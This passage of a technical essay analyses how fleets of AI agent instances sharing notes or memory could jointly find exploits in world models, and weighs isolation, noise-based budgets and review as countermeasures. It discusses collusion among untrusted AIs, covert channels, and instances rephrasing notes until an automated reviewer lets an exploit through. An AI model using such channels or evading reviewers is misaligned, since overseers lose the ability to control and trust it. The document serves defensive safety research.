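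Searching through plans in a world model works in much the same way. A plan corresponds to a design, and its predicted score corresponds to a test result. The model, like the test set, is a fixed substitute for the world. The search is adaptive if later attempts depend on earlier results.

Suppose an analyst asks k questions about n examples, and each question has an answer between 0 and 1, such as the share of examples that a design gets right. For one question fixed in advance, the chance that the answer is off by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2nτ²). For k such questions, the chance that any answer is off by more than τ is at most k times that, so the largest error is about √(log k / n). If each question can depend on all earlier answers, the calculation has to include every question she might have asked. The number of possible answer sequences grows exponentially with k, so its logarithm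 grows in proportion to k and the error can reach about √(k/n). Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, give both rates and add that random noise in the answers can reduce the second to about k^(1/4)/√n.

With a million examples, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the errors are:

| Number of questions | All fixed in advance | Each may depend on all earlier answers |
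|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 1 |

An error of 1 means that the answers are worthless.

By the same counting argument, isolation keeps the error small. Ten thousand isolated instances with 100 questions each ask a million questions between them, but no chain of dependent questions is longer than 100. There are 10,000 times as many possible sequences as for one instance, which adds only log 10,000 to the logarithm. The error is therefore about √((100 + log 10,000)/n), or roughly 0.01 for a million examples. If the instances can read each other's answers in a shared store, the chain can be a million questions long and the error can reach 1, which leaves no guarantee.

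A short chain can be enough. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an analyst whose data are pure noise. Suppose she has 500 measurements for each of 10,000 people, and every measurement has a true average of zero and a standard deviation of one. She asks whether each measurement's average in the data is above or below zero. She then combines all 500 into one score, adding the measurements whose averages are above zero and subtracting those whose averages are below. A single measurement's average is typically off by only 0.008. The combined score, rescaled to a standard deviation of one, has an average of about 0.18 in the data, although its true average is zero.

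Five hundred isolated instances could have asked the first 500 questions without any of them being noticeably misled. The error appears when somebody combines all the answers. No single answer is an exploit, so a reviewer who checked the entries one by one would find nothing wrong.

Dwork and colleagues ran an experiment with 10,000 random attributes and labels decided by coin flips. Their simulated analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed related to the labels in both the training data and a test set of 10,000 examples. The classifier built from these attributes was right on more than 63% of the test set, although no classifier could have been right more than half the time on new data.

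Organisers of machine-learning competitions have tried something like a per-instance limit. Contestants submit predictions and see their scores on a hidden test set. They can cheat by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score better than chance and combining them by majority vote. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt propose showing a contestant a new score only when a submission clearly beats that contestant's previous best. With this rule, k random submissions inflate the final score by at most about √(log k / n), where n is the number of test examples.

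However, the protection applies per account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* shows that it fails when a contestant opens a new account for every submission, an attack described in that 2015 paper. Competition hosts therefore also disqualify people who secretly open extra accounts. A fleet with a shared notebook is much like one contestant with 10,000 accounts, even if no instance intends to cheat.

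The rate √(k/n) is a worst case, and few analysts use every earlier answer effectively enough to reach it. Zrnic and Hardt consider analysts who gradually forget, so that the influence of an old answer shrinks by a factor λ at each step. Leaving out constants, the error is then √(K log k / n), where K = log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ). If λ is 0.9, K is about 22, and the error after a million questions about a million examples is roughly 0.02 instead of 1. If λ is 0.99, the error is about 0.08. Zrnic and Hardt use this idea to explain why gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, overfits less than the worst case would suggest.

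An instance that begins each task with an empty context forgets even more. A permanent store removes the protection that forgetting provides, because instances can read a result from last year as easily as one from this morning. The worst-case rates do not show whether instances would make full use of such a store.

### Where the comparison with a test set breaks down

The formulas for test sets don't give numbers for world models. Errors in a test set come from chance and shrink as the sample grows. A world model can also be wrong because its designers left something out, as in the earlier example of black ice, and more data from dry roads would not help. A model that engineers wrote by hand has no sample size n. But in world models too, a long chain of dependent questions can find errors that the same number of separate questions would miss.

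Replacing a test set is also easier than replacing a world model. Researchers who suspect that they have overfit to a test set by reusing it can collect a new one with different chance quirks. A second world model built by the same team from the same data would probably have many of the same errors as the first, so old exploits might still work.

The theory also assumes that analysts see only the answers to their questions, but an instance that can read the world model's code or weights could look for weak points directly, without scoring any plans. A limit that counts only scored plans would not include this work, even if it covered the whole fleet.

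The comparison also leaves out what instances learn by acting. An instance that only searches the model can find a plan that scores well, but it usually cannot tell whether the plan is good or the model is mistaken. If it shares the plan, other instances may carry out an exploit without knowing it. An instance that carries out the plan can compare the result with the model's prediction and, if they differ, learn where the model is wrong. Other instances could use that knowledge to avoid the plan, or to deliberately look for more plans that benefit from the same error.

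Counting candidates, even across the whole fleet, measures only the first kind of learning. An instance that tries one plan and sees the prediction fail has used only one candidate, but it may have learned something about the model that a million more queries to it would not have revealed.

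## The case for isolating instances, and what isolation costs

The most direct way to stop limited searches from adding up is to close the channels between them. Each instance would start with only its instructions and, when its task ended, lose whatever it had found. With a limit of 100 plans, no search would then cover more than 100, however many instances were running. Several researchers have proposed partly isolated AI systems, mostly to prevent other dangers, but each design leaves at least one channel open.

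### Services that finish a task and stop

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can get everything they want from highly capable AI by using a large collection of services, without building a single agent with long-term goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. This includes translation, even though a good translator needs to know a lot about the world, but excludes an AI that runs a company for profit indefinitely.

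Drexler lists several controls that developers can apply without understanding how a system works inside. They can ration the information it receives, limit its size, and restore it to a saved checkpoint, which removes anything it has picked up since. For systems that answer questions, he recommends fixed, "memory-free" instances, so that each answer comes from a system with no knowledge of earlier answers.

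A model with fixed weights still has memory if it can write somewhere. Many of today's agents have fixed weights but keep notes in files, and an instance that reads an earlier instance's notes can continue its search. Restoring the model to a checkpoint doesn't prevent this unless the developers also restore the files.

Drexler still wants services to keep learning. He expects developers to pool the experience of thousands or millions of deployed systems and train new versions on it centrally, as Tesla did with its cars. N systems can collect a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one system would take. But this training also remains a channel between instances. An exploit that one instance stumbles on can't reach the others immediately, but it may reach all of them through the next version. Central training at least lets developers test each version before they release it.

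*Reframing Superintelligence* describes a world of many specialised systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises that work for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers now adapt to many tasks. Foundation models matter for isolation because if a thousand services run on the same one, a single training update can change them all.

### Preventing collusion is a different problem

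Drexler's argument for memory-free instances is mainly about collusion. He wants people to be able to use several untrusted AI systems to check one another's work, and a common objection is that very capable systems would cooperate to deceive their users. He replies that collusion is fragile, and that it becomes harder when there are many systems, a single defector can ruin the plan, the systems have different histories and objectives, and each makes one decision without seeing what the others do.

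He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, with comments from 2025. The later list adds restricted communication, which is the part most relevant to shared discoveries. He recommends a sparse, carefully designed network of connections between components.

Some of the other conditions don't prevent exploits from building up, and a few make the buildup worse. Having 10,000 instances makes a conspiracy fragile, because any of them can expose it, but it helps a search, because only one of them needs to succeed. Differences between instances can also help a search, since different systems look in different places. A critic with a different world model is still worth using, because it may notice an error that all copies of the proposer's model share.

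*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* recommends an organisation that deliberately includes channels between AI systems. Competing AI models propose and criticise plans, humans choose one with advice from other AI systems, and specialised agents carry it out under supervision. If ten models each compare 100 plans and submit their best, the plan the humans choose will have been selected from 1,000. Criticism may remove bad plans, but if the proposers can read it and try again, it may also show them which weaknesses to hide.

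A standard reply to Drexler is that superhuman systems could coordinate without exchanging messages, by predicting what the others would do. This reply is weaker for exploits than for collusion, because an instance that correctly predicts that others would use an exploit still has to find it. Copies of the same model may find it independently because they tend to try the same things, but the sum of the individual expected harms already includes this correlation.

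### A sealed room does not erase what the agent learns

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a more literal form of isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining steps earn zero reward.

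BoMAI chooses actions only to maximize the current episode's reward. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it can earn no more reward in that episode. It therefore has no reason to seek power outside the room, even if it would be good at getting it.

BoMAI also has to believe this, and it learns its beliefs from experience. It might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could change after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, that theory fits the evidence as well as the correct one. Cohen and colleagues therefore favour world models that need little working memory during an episode. If a model needs ℓ memory cells, its initial probability includes a factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks events outside the room while the door is closed should need more cells than one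 that tracks only the room, so a small β gives it a much lower initial probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually uses only world models that give it no such ambitions, with a probability that approaches one as β approaches zero. The proof assumes that the harmful models need more memory. As evidence, they point out that agents that did well on a set of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments, which supports the assumption only in a very general way. The theorem also doesn't specify how long BoMAI takes to stop using the harmful models. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, acknowledge that nobody could run BoMAI, but hope that practical systems can adopt its main features.

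BoMAI carries what it learns from one episode to the next, although the room separates the episodes' rewards. Before each episode, BoMAI selects the world model that is most probable given all earlier episodes, then looks for the best plan in that model. If an operator gives a high reward for a persuasive but false argument, the world model will predict high rewards for similar arguments, and BoMAI can use them in the next episode. Its search for ways to impress the operator is therefore cumulative, even though it has no incentive to plan across episodes.

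Cohen and colleagues recognise that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, whether or not it is correct. They think it is safe enough for developers to fix this by trial and error, because an agent without outside ambitions gives them time to learn from mistakes. For example, after discovering that one solution was faulty, developers could ask BoMAI for the strongest argument against its next proposal. This is sensible, but it relies on people carrying information from one episode to the next. Cohen and colleagues also mention that many instances of BoMAI could consult the same human mentor, who could then pass ideas between them.

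In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose replacing AI agents with a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. It would have no motive to search for exploits, but the people or programs questioning it could still search for them. If 10,000 planning agents put their plans to the same Scientist AI and compared the answers, they would again be searching one world model together.

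### What complete isolation would require

Computer scientists studied isolation long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking it. In one leak he described, a program that remembers a customer's data after it finishes can give that data to the program's owner the next time the owner calls it.

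A program without memory can still leak information in other ways. It can write a file, send a message to another program or encode a few numbers in the customer's bill. It can also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, so that another program can detect the pattern by how much it slows down. Lampson called a route like the last one, which nobody built for communication, a "covert channel". His solution was to let a confined program call only programs that are trusted or confined themselves, and to let the customer decide everything that the program could use as a signal, such as its running time.

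AI instances on shared hardware have similar channels. If a provider stores recently processed text to avoid processing it again, an instance could learn from a fast response that another instance has already submitted the same text. It can tell from a long queue that other instances are busy. An instance that leaves a test database in an unusual state has passed information to whoever runs the next test.

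Lampson was worried about programs written to leak data. An AI instance may not intend to tell anyone anything, and a slow, noisy channel is much less useful without that intent. A leftover file could easily describe an exploit by accident, but a pattern of delays hardly ever will. Files and databases are therefore a more urgent concern than timing for developers worried about accidental accumulation.

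Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a precise definition of complete isolation in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing that the first group does affects what the second can see. To test this, take the complete history h of everyone's commands, delete all the commands from group A, and run the system again. Noninterference requires that group B see the same output in both cases:

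output to B after h = output to B after (h without A's commands).

Because AI instances behave partly at random, the natural version of the definition is that removing A from history would not change the probabilities of B's possible inputs. A fleet is completely isolated if this holds for every pair of instances, in both directions. An advantage of this definition is that it doesn't require a list of channels, since any change in what B receives when A is removed means that a channel exists somewhere.

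Complete isolation is realistic for research and testing, where each instance can run in its own copy of a simulated environment. It is seldom realistic in deployment, because instances that act in the real world usually change what other instances find there. If one books the last seat on a flight, the next will find the flight full.

Small leaks of information between instances need not ruin the guarantee. A message of k bits raises the bound on a risk by a factor of at most 2^k, according to a counting argument by Dwork and colleagues. Suppose an instance can learn only its position in a queue of 16 from the others, which is four bits. A risk of at most one in ten million then becomes at most one in 625,000. The actual increase would probably be close to zero, because an instance's queue position is unlikely to be related to errors in the world model. For a notebook with thousands of words,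 the factor is so large that the bound gives no assurance.

Noninterference also does not restrict what instances have in common from the start. Ten thousand copies of one model could satisfy it while all using an exploit they learned in training.

### Search queries that became web pages

In March 2026, Anthropic reported an accidental channel between agents in a post about its model Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Some shopping sites automatically create a permanent page for each search, with the query in the page's address. Agents working on BrowseComp had typed parts of their questions into these sites. Search engines could index the resulting pages, and later agents working on the same questions came across them.

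One of those agents correctly concluded that several AI agents had searched for the same puzzle before and had left a trail of queries. The agents had no shared memory, and nobody had meant them to communicate. They found one another's traces partly because the same puzzle leads similar agents to similar searches. Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared environment stigmergy. The usual example is ants following scent trails.

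The pages contained queries, which could reveal how an earlier agent had broken the puzzle into parts or what answer it suspected. They did not contain a verified answer or show whether a query had produced anything useful. A later agent might still infer some progress. If the first queries are about a type of event and later ones name a particular person, an earlier agent probably thought that person was a good candidate. It is unclear whether any agent gained from the traces.

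Finding a leaked answer is a more familiar problem. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that retrieve a page containing a test question and its answer, which they can copy. Corrections in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* suggest how much such leaks affect BrowseComp scores. An improved check found 11 unintended solutions in a multi-agent set-up's results. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight of them, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. These numbers do not measure the effect of the query pages.

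The agents failed Goguen and Meseguer's test for isolation, because the later ones would have seen a different web if the earlier ones had never run. Anthropic found that blocking particular addresses was not enough to prevent contamination, and new query pages can appear on any site that works this way. Developers could instead give every agent the same frozen copy of the web. This would close the channel, but the agents could no longer look up anything recent, fill in forms or buy things.

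### An outer training loop can connect separate episodes

Even if running instances exchange nothing, the process that trains them may connect their experiences. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with agents that were supposed to consider only their immediate reward. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns it half a point more than cooperating at the current step but reduces its reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that ignores the future should therefore always defect, and with ordinary training the agents nearly always did.

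Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that happened to cooperate earned more at later steps, so the outer loop copied them. Cooperation often spread through the population this way, even though each agent still learned only from immediate rewards. The effect was greater in larger populations and with more frequent copying.

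It occurred even when the outer loop copied agents after every step, which left no time for an agent's choice to pay off before the next selection. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, and so tends to have a higher reward when the loop compares agents. A control experiment without an outer loop supports this. Q-learning, a simple learning method that was also set to ignore the future, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because its current choices were correlated with its previous ones.

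These experiments are a proxy, because cooperation in this game is not an exploit of a world model. They share the selection step with deployment training. If developers train the next version on the highest-scoring transcripts, they favour whatever produced those scores, including exploits and the effects of earlier instances on the environment, even if no instance remembers anything.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. In the simple tests this reduced cooperation almost to the normal level, though with ten agents and copying after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

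Context swapping didn't work well in a more complicated test with a simulated news recommender, where recommending an article increased users' interest in similar articles and changed which users came back. The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, even with context swapping. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so developers who tested only weaker systems would not have seen it.

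To isolate instances properly, developers would have to stop training on deployment data, or at least stop selecting it by score. They would then lose the improvements that such training brings.

### What shared memory is worth

Isolation slows the discovery of useful methods for the same reason it slows the discovery of exploits. In the slot-machine problem, 10,000 players who never communicate are no faster than one, whether they are looking for a good machine or a flaw in the casino's software.

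*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a written memory, which the model updates after each question and reads before the next. One of the tests was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved about 10% of the puzzles without the memory and 99% with it. The model discovered that a short Python program could solve them, saved the program in its memory and used it from then on.

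The notebook helped much less with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by about 9%. Knowing how to solve an organic chemistry problem is of little use when the next question is about black holes. In the Game of 24, by contrast, one discovery was enough to solve nearly every later puzzle. An exploit in a world model could spread through a notebook in the same way, so the tasks that benefit most from shared memory may be the ones where a shared exploit does the most damage.

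*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a memory on more practical work. An agent attempted 684 tasks on simulated websites, including shops, a forum and a code-hosting service. After each task, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded and wrote down general lessons from the attempt, including lessons from failures. Before the next task, the agent retrieved the most relevant lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%. Two other models gained 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. On a benchmark of software repairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 34.2% to 38.8%.

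These gains are useful, but small enough that some developers would give them up. In the experiment, retrieving one past experience also worked better than retrieving several, which suggests that a narrow channel can provide much of the benefit. But the agent recorded its lessons without access to the correct results, so if the judging model mistook an exploit for a success, the exploit would be stored as a recommended strategy for later tasks.

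Both experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. A stronger model might need fewer hints because it could work out the Python program for itself every time. It might also make better use of a long history of notes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much isolation would reduce the performance of the best models at the end of 2026.

On some projects, agents can't make progress unless they share their work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). A proof of that length consists of many smaller results that depend on one another. If the agents couldn't have used one another's results, each would have had to prove everything it needed by itself. Agents writing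 a large program also need to share their work, because each agent's code has to work with the others' code.

Other tasks need no sharing. An instance can usually translate a letter or check an invoice without knowing what other instances did. A company might want all its translations to use the same technical terms, but people could write a list of those terms and give it to every instance, and the list would contain only what they chose to include.

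### Partial cuts

Since the benefits of sharing are uneven, developers could close some channels and leave others open. A natural choice is to let instances share freely while they work on one task and to delete everything when it ends. This keeps most of the advantage for large projects, where the agents mainly need one another's current work, but loses the kind of gain that *ReasoningBank* measured.

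The protection depends on the size of the teams. Take again the exploit that needs five steps, where each try finds the next step with a probability of one in 1,000 and each of 10,000 instances may make 100 tries. If the instances form separate teams that share their progress perfectly, the results are:

| Instances per team | Chance that at least one team finds the exploit | Expected number of instances that have it |
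|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 97% | 36 |
| 100 | practically 100% | 9,700 |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 10,000 |

Teams of ten give almost no protection against the exploit being found, but they do limit its spread, to an average of 36 instances. Teams of 100 lose this advantage too, since nearly every team can find the exploit for itself. Even teams of ten would be too large if the exploit could cause a disaster the first time anyone used it, but if the harm is limited to each instance's own task, the reduction from 10,000 instances to 36 is worthwhile.

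Many companies already have another reason to separate their instances by customer, which is that customers don't want their data to reach competitors. How well this limits exploits depends on the largest customers. In the earlier example, each instance draws 100 plans and each plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of being disastrous. If a customer has g instances and all of them copy the best plan in their common pool, the expected number of disasters for that customer is at most

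g × (100g) × 10^-9 = g² × 10^-7.

For 10,000 customers with one instance each, the total is at most 0.001. If one customer has 5,000 instances and 5,000 other customers have one each, the total is about 2.5, nearly all of it from the large customer. The average in the second case is only about two instances per customer, so it is a poor guide to the total. Separating instances by customer also fails if the developer trains a common model on data from all customers.

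A third option is to delay sharing. Instances could write to a shared store at any time, but others could read the entries only later, for example at the end of each month. Suppose each instance has 100 tries per month. With immediate sharing, the 10,000 instances would need about 5,000 tries to find all five steps, which would take a few hours. With monthly sharing, there is about a 78% chance that some instance finds three of the steps in the first month. All instances can then start the second month from the best result so far, and the fleet has about a 95% chance of having the complete exploit by the end of that month.

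The delay therefore extends the time to discovery from a few hours to two months, but doesn't by itself prevent the discovery. Two months may be enough to prevent it if someone inspects the entries in that time, or if the developers correct the world model so often that old steps no longer work.

If the shared store deletes entries after a fixed time, instances can still use a new discovery immediately, but any search that takes longer than that has to start again. This could stop the fleet from assembling an exploit that takes a year, provided that instances don't keep copying old notes into new ones, but it wouldn't stop an exploit that the fleet can find in a few hours.

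## The case for measuring and filtering what instances share

A developer can keep shared memory but limit what passes through it. One option is to measure how much information gets through and stop sharing at a set amount. The methods for doing this have mathematical guarantees, but they were built for data sets, not world models. Another option is to inspect what instances write and hold back anything that looks like an exploit. This works with any kind of store but has no such guarantees.

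### Why protecting privacy also prevents overfitting

A hospital might want to publish statistics without revealing anything about a particular patient. Differential privacy requires that every possible result would have been almost as likely if any one patient's record had been different. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of results,

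P(M(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(S′) ∈ O).

With ε = 0.1, changing one record makes any result at most 10.5% more likely. A weaker version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures. Most procedures meet the definition by adding noise. One patient can change a count by at most one, so noise with a standard deviation of about 14 is enough for ε = 0.1.

The same limit restricts overfitting. Suppose a procedure with ε = 0.1 uses a test set to pick a classifier. If one test example were replaced with a fresh one, the procedure would pick each classifier with nearly the same probability. The chosen classifier's chance of being right about an example in the test set is therefore at most e^0.1 times its chance of being right about a new one. If its true accuracy is 50%, its average accuracy on the test set cannot exceed about 55%.

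Dwork and colleagues proved stronger versions of this result, which limit the chance of a large error as well as the average error. Their proof covers any way of choosing the next question, because nothing an analyst does with private answers can make them less private. But the privacy losses from separate answers add up. A hundred answers with ε = 0.01 each have a total ε of at most 1, or about 0.54 if δ may be one in a million.

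### A thousand questions about ten thousand examples

If each question may depend on earlier answers, plain averages can be off by about √(k/n). For k = 1,000 questions and n = 10,000 examples, that is 0.32. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, explains that adding noise with a standard deviation of about k^(1/4)/√n to every answer reduces the error to about 0.06. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. The actual error can be much smaller than 0.32. In Smith's example with the same proportions, an analyst combines the answers about purely random data into a classifier that seems to be right 55% of the time, when its true accuracy is 50%.

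Noise makes the answers more reliable even though it makes each one roughly ten times less precise. A single average over 10,000 examples is typically off by at most 0.005, but an analyst overfits by collecting many of these small deviations, and the noise hides them. To get the same worst-case error from plain averages, the analyst would need about 316,000 examples, according to the bounds in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015).

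Asking questions in batches also helps. If k questions about n examples come in r batches, and each batch depends only on answers to earlier ones, a suitable algorithm can keep the error to about √(r log k / n). Instances that share their results once a month have 12 batches a year. For a million questions about a million examples, the error would then be about 0.013, whereas plain averages could be off by as much as 1. Monthly sharing needs such an algorithm to keep the error this low, because two batches are enough to overfit badly if the answers are plain averages.

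### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues turned these ideas into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can study a training set freely, but only the algorithm can read a second set, the holdout. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget B.
2. The analyst submits a question, such as how often a classifier is right.
3. The algorithm computes the answer on both sets and compares the difference with the threshold, after adding a little noise.
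4. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the answer from the training set, and the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
5. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout's answer with noise and reduces B by one.
6. When B reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Only surprises count against the analyst's limit, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of surprises grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, an ordinary test set put a useless classifier's accuracy at 63%, while Thresholdout's estimate stayed close to the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the 10,000 attributes slightly informative, their analyst still found a good classifier. They used less noise than their proof requires, so the theorem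 does not cover these runs.

For a planning agent, the world model could serve as the training set, and records of real-world outcomes could serve as the holdout. An instance would normally learn only that the records agree with the model's prediction. When they disagreed, it would get a correction and use up part of the budget.

### The Ladder

The leaderboard rule from *The Ladder* achieves something similar without noise. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as 0.01. For each submission, the leaderboard computes the score on the hidden labels. If the new score beats the displayed one by more than η, the leaderboard displays it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the display stays the same.

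Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the display can change only about 1/η times, however many submissions a contestant makes. A full record of the feedback is therefore short, because it lists only when the display changed and to what. Short records allow few possible sequences of submissions, and Blum and Hardt add up the chance of a large error over all of them. The displayed score is off by at most about (log k / n)^(1/3), leaving out constants. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.09, somewhat worse than the 0.06 from adding noise. For a million submissions, it is only 0.11, compared with 0.32 from adding noise.

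The drawback is that contestants learn nothing about submissions that fall short of their best. Blum and Hardt found that this mattered little when they recomputed the leaderboard of a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The ranking of the top ten hardly changed, though that competition had little overfitting to begin with.

For a contestant with M accounts, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* gives an error of about (M log k / n)^(1/3). With the same 1,000 submissions, the error rises from 0.09 for one account to 0.19 for ten and 0.41 for a hundred. A fleet's instances should therefore share one displayed best score. Blum and Hardt describe a version that doesn't assume one account per contestant and keeps a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard.

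### One-bit feedback and 32-token notes

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested limits of this kind on AI agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Their experiments are a proxy, because the agents could overfit to validation data, a kind of test set, rather than to a world model. Agents based on Claude Opus tried to train good models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Some agents saw a numerical score after each attempt, while others saw only one bit showing whether the new model beat the best so far. The one-bit agents did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks.

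The guarantee was also fairly tight. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the feedback can take only about 14 million forms, so it carries less than 24 bits of information. With 5,000 validation examples, the measured accuracy of every model that set a new best is then within about 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

Bertran and colleagues also had one agent summarise a strategy for another in at most 32 tokens, or word fragments. The second agent, starting fresh, tried to reproduce the result from this note and the training data. It came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Of the 102 models that set a new best, 38 were clearly overfitted. The short notes filtered out these false improvements,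 since fresh agents with 128-token notes reproduced none of the 38 overfitted scores but 58 of the other 64.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit channels without closing them. But the agents had overfitted mainly by training on the validation examples, which the fresh agents couldn't see and which don't fit into 128 tokens. Instances that share a world model can all reach the same errors, and a single sentence may be enough to describe an exploit. The formal guarantee for notes is also much weaker than the experimental result. With 5,000 examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound on overfitting for a 32-token note is about 20 percentage points.

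### An information budget for a fleet

For a fleet of instances, a query is anything that returns information about where the world model is wrong, such as scoring a plan or submitting one to a safety check. If the answers to all queries pass through one noisy interface, there is no need to count the notes that instances write to one another, because discussing the answers can't extract more information than they contain.

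The interface has to be the only source of such information. An instance with its own copy of the world model can query it without limit, and an instance that acts in the world may see a prediction fail. Bertran and colleagues enforced their limits in the software around the agents rather than relying on instructions. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that an agent with internet access could download or construct the hidden data itself. In that study, the researchers assembled the holdout only after the agent's search ended.

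A single counter has to track questions from the whole fleet, including instances that have stopped. If the fleet asks a million questions, keeping the error to about 0.1 would take 100,000 examples if noise is added to the answers and 100 million if it isn't. One careless instance could use up the shared budget, so the operator would probably have to give each instance a quota within the total.

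When the budget runs out, the operator can stop the instances, let them continue without the check, or collect new data. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a system of agents that follows a strict version of the last option. It keeps held-out results out of the agents' memory and requires a fresh held-out set for any revision guided by those results. New data is easy to get for a company with thousands of deliveries a day, but not for one that wants to know how its plans would work in a rare emergency.

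Even a well-run budget protects only against chance errors. Noise of 0.06 hides small accidental deviations, but not a plan that the model overrates by 0.5. Thresholdout also won't detect the problem if the model and the holdout both leave out icy roads.

### Discoveries that many instances make

A developer can also apply differential privacy to the instances themselves, so that no single instance's experience affects the shared store much. Suppose each of 10,000 instances may submit one note a day in a standard form. The store counts identical notes, adds noise with a standard deviation of 14 to each count, and publishes the notes whose noisy count exceeds 200. A note that only one instance submits then has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being published.

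The protection weakens quickly when several instances find the same thing. For one instance, ε = 0.1 allows a change in probability of at most 10.5%. For a group of m instances, the permitted factor is e^(0.1m), which is 2.7 for ten instances and about 22,000 for a hundred. An exploit that hundreds of instances discover independently therefore gets through, and copies of one model are especially likely to discover the same exploit.

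Suppose the fleet is looking for the five-step exploit from the earlier example, and every instance has its 100 tries per day. About 950 instances find the first step on the first day, so the store publishes it. The next day all 10,000 instances start from there, and about 950 find the second step. The complete exploit appears in the store on the fifth day, though a few instances have probably found it by the third or fourth. But if the first step had a one-in-a-million chance per try instead of one in 1,000, only about one instance a day would find it, and the store wouldn't publish it.

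Such a filter therefore stops rare discoveries and lets common ones through, whether or not they are exploits. This is a drawback when a rare discovery is useful. In the Game of 24, for example, one Python program solved nearly every puzzle, but a store with a threshold of 200 would have held it back until about 200 instances had found it. The discoveries counted also have to be independent. If one instance can send its note to 300 others by another route, and they all submit it, the note will pass the filter even though only one instance made the discovery.

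### Reviewing what goes into the store

A reviewer, unlike a counter, can try to tell an exploit from a good idea, but human review is expensive at this scale. If 10,000 instances each write one note a day and a person needs five minutes per note, the company needs about 104 full-time reviewers. Reviewers could check only the notes that many instances are about to use, but they would still miss exploits that consist of several harmless-looking notes.

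An automated reviewer costs little to run, but instances can learn from its verdicts what gets through. Suppose it misses 1% of the ways to phrase an exploit, and an instance keeps rewriting a rejected note until a version passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that a version has passed after 100 attempts is about 63%. Explaining each rejection would make it easier to find a version that passes. The operator should therefore limit resubmissions and count them across the whole fleet, as with any other check.

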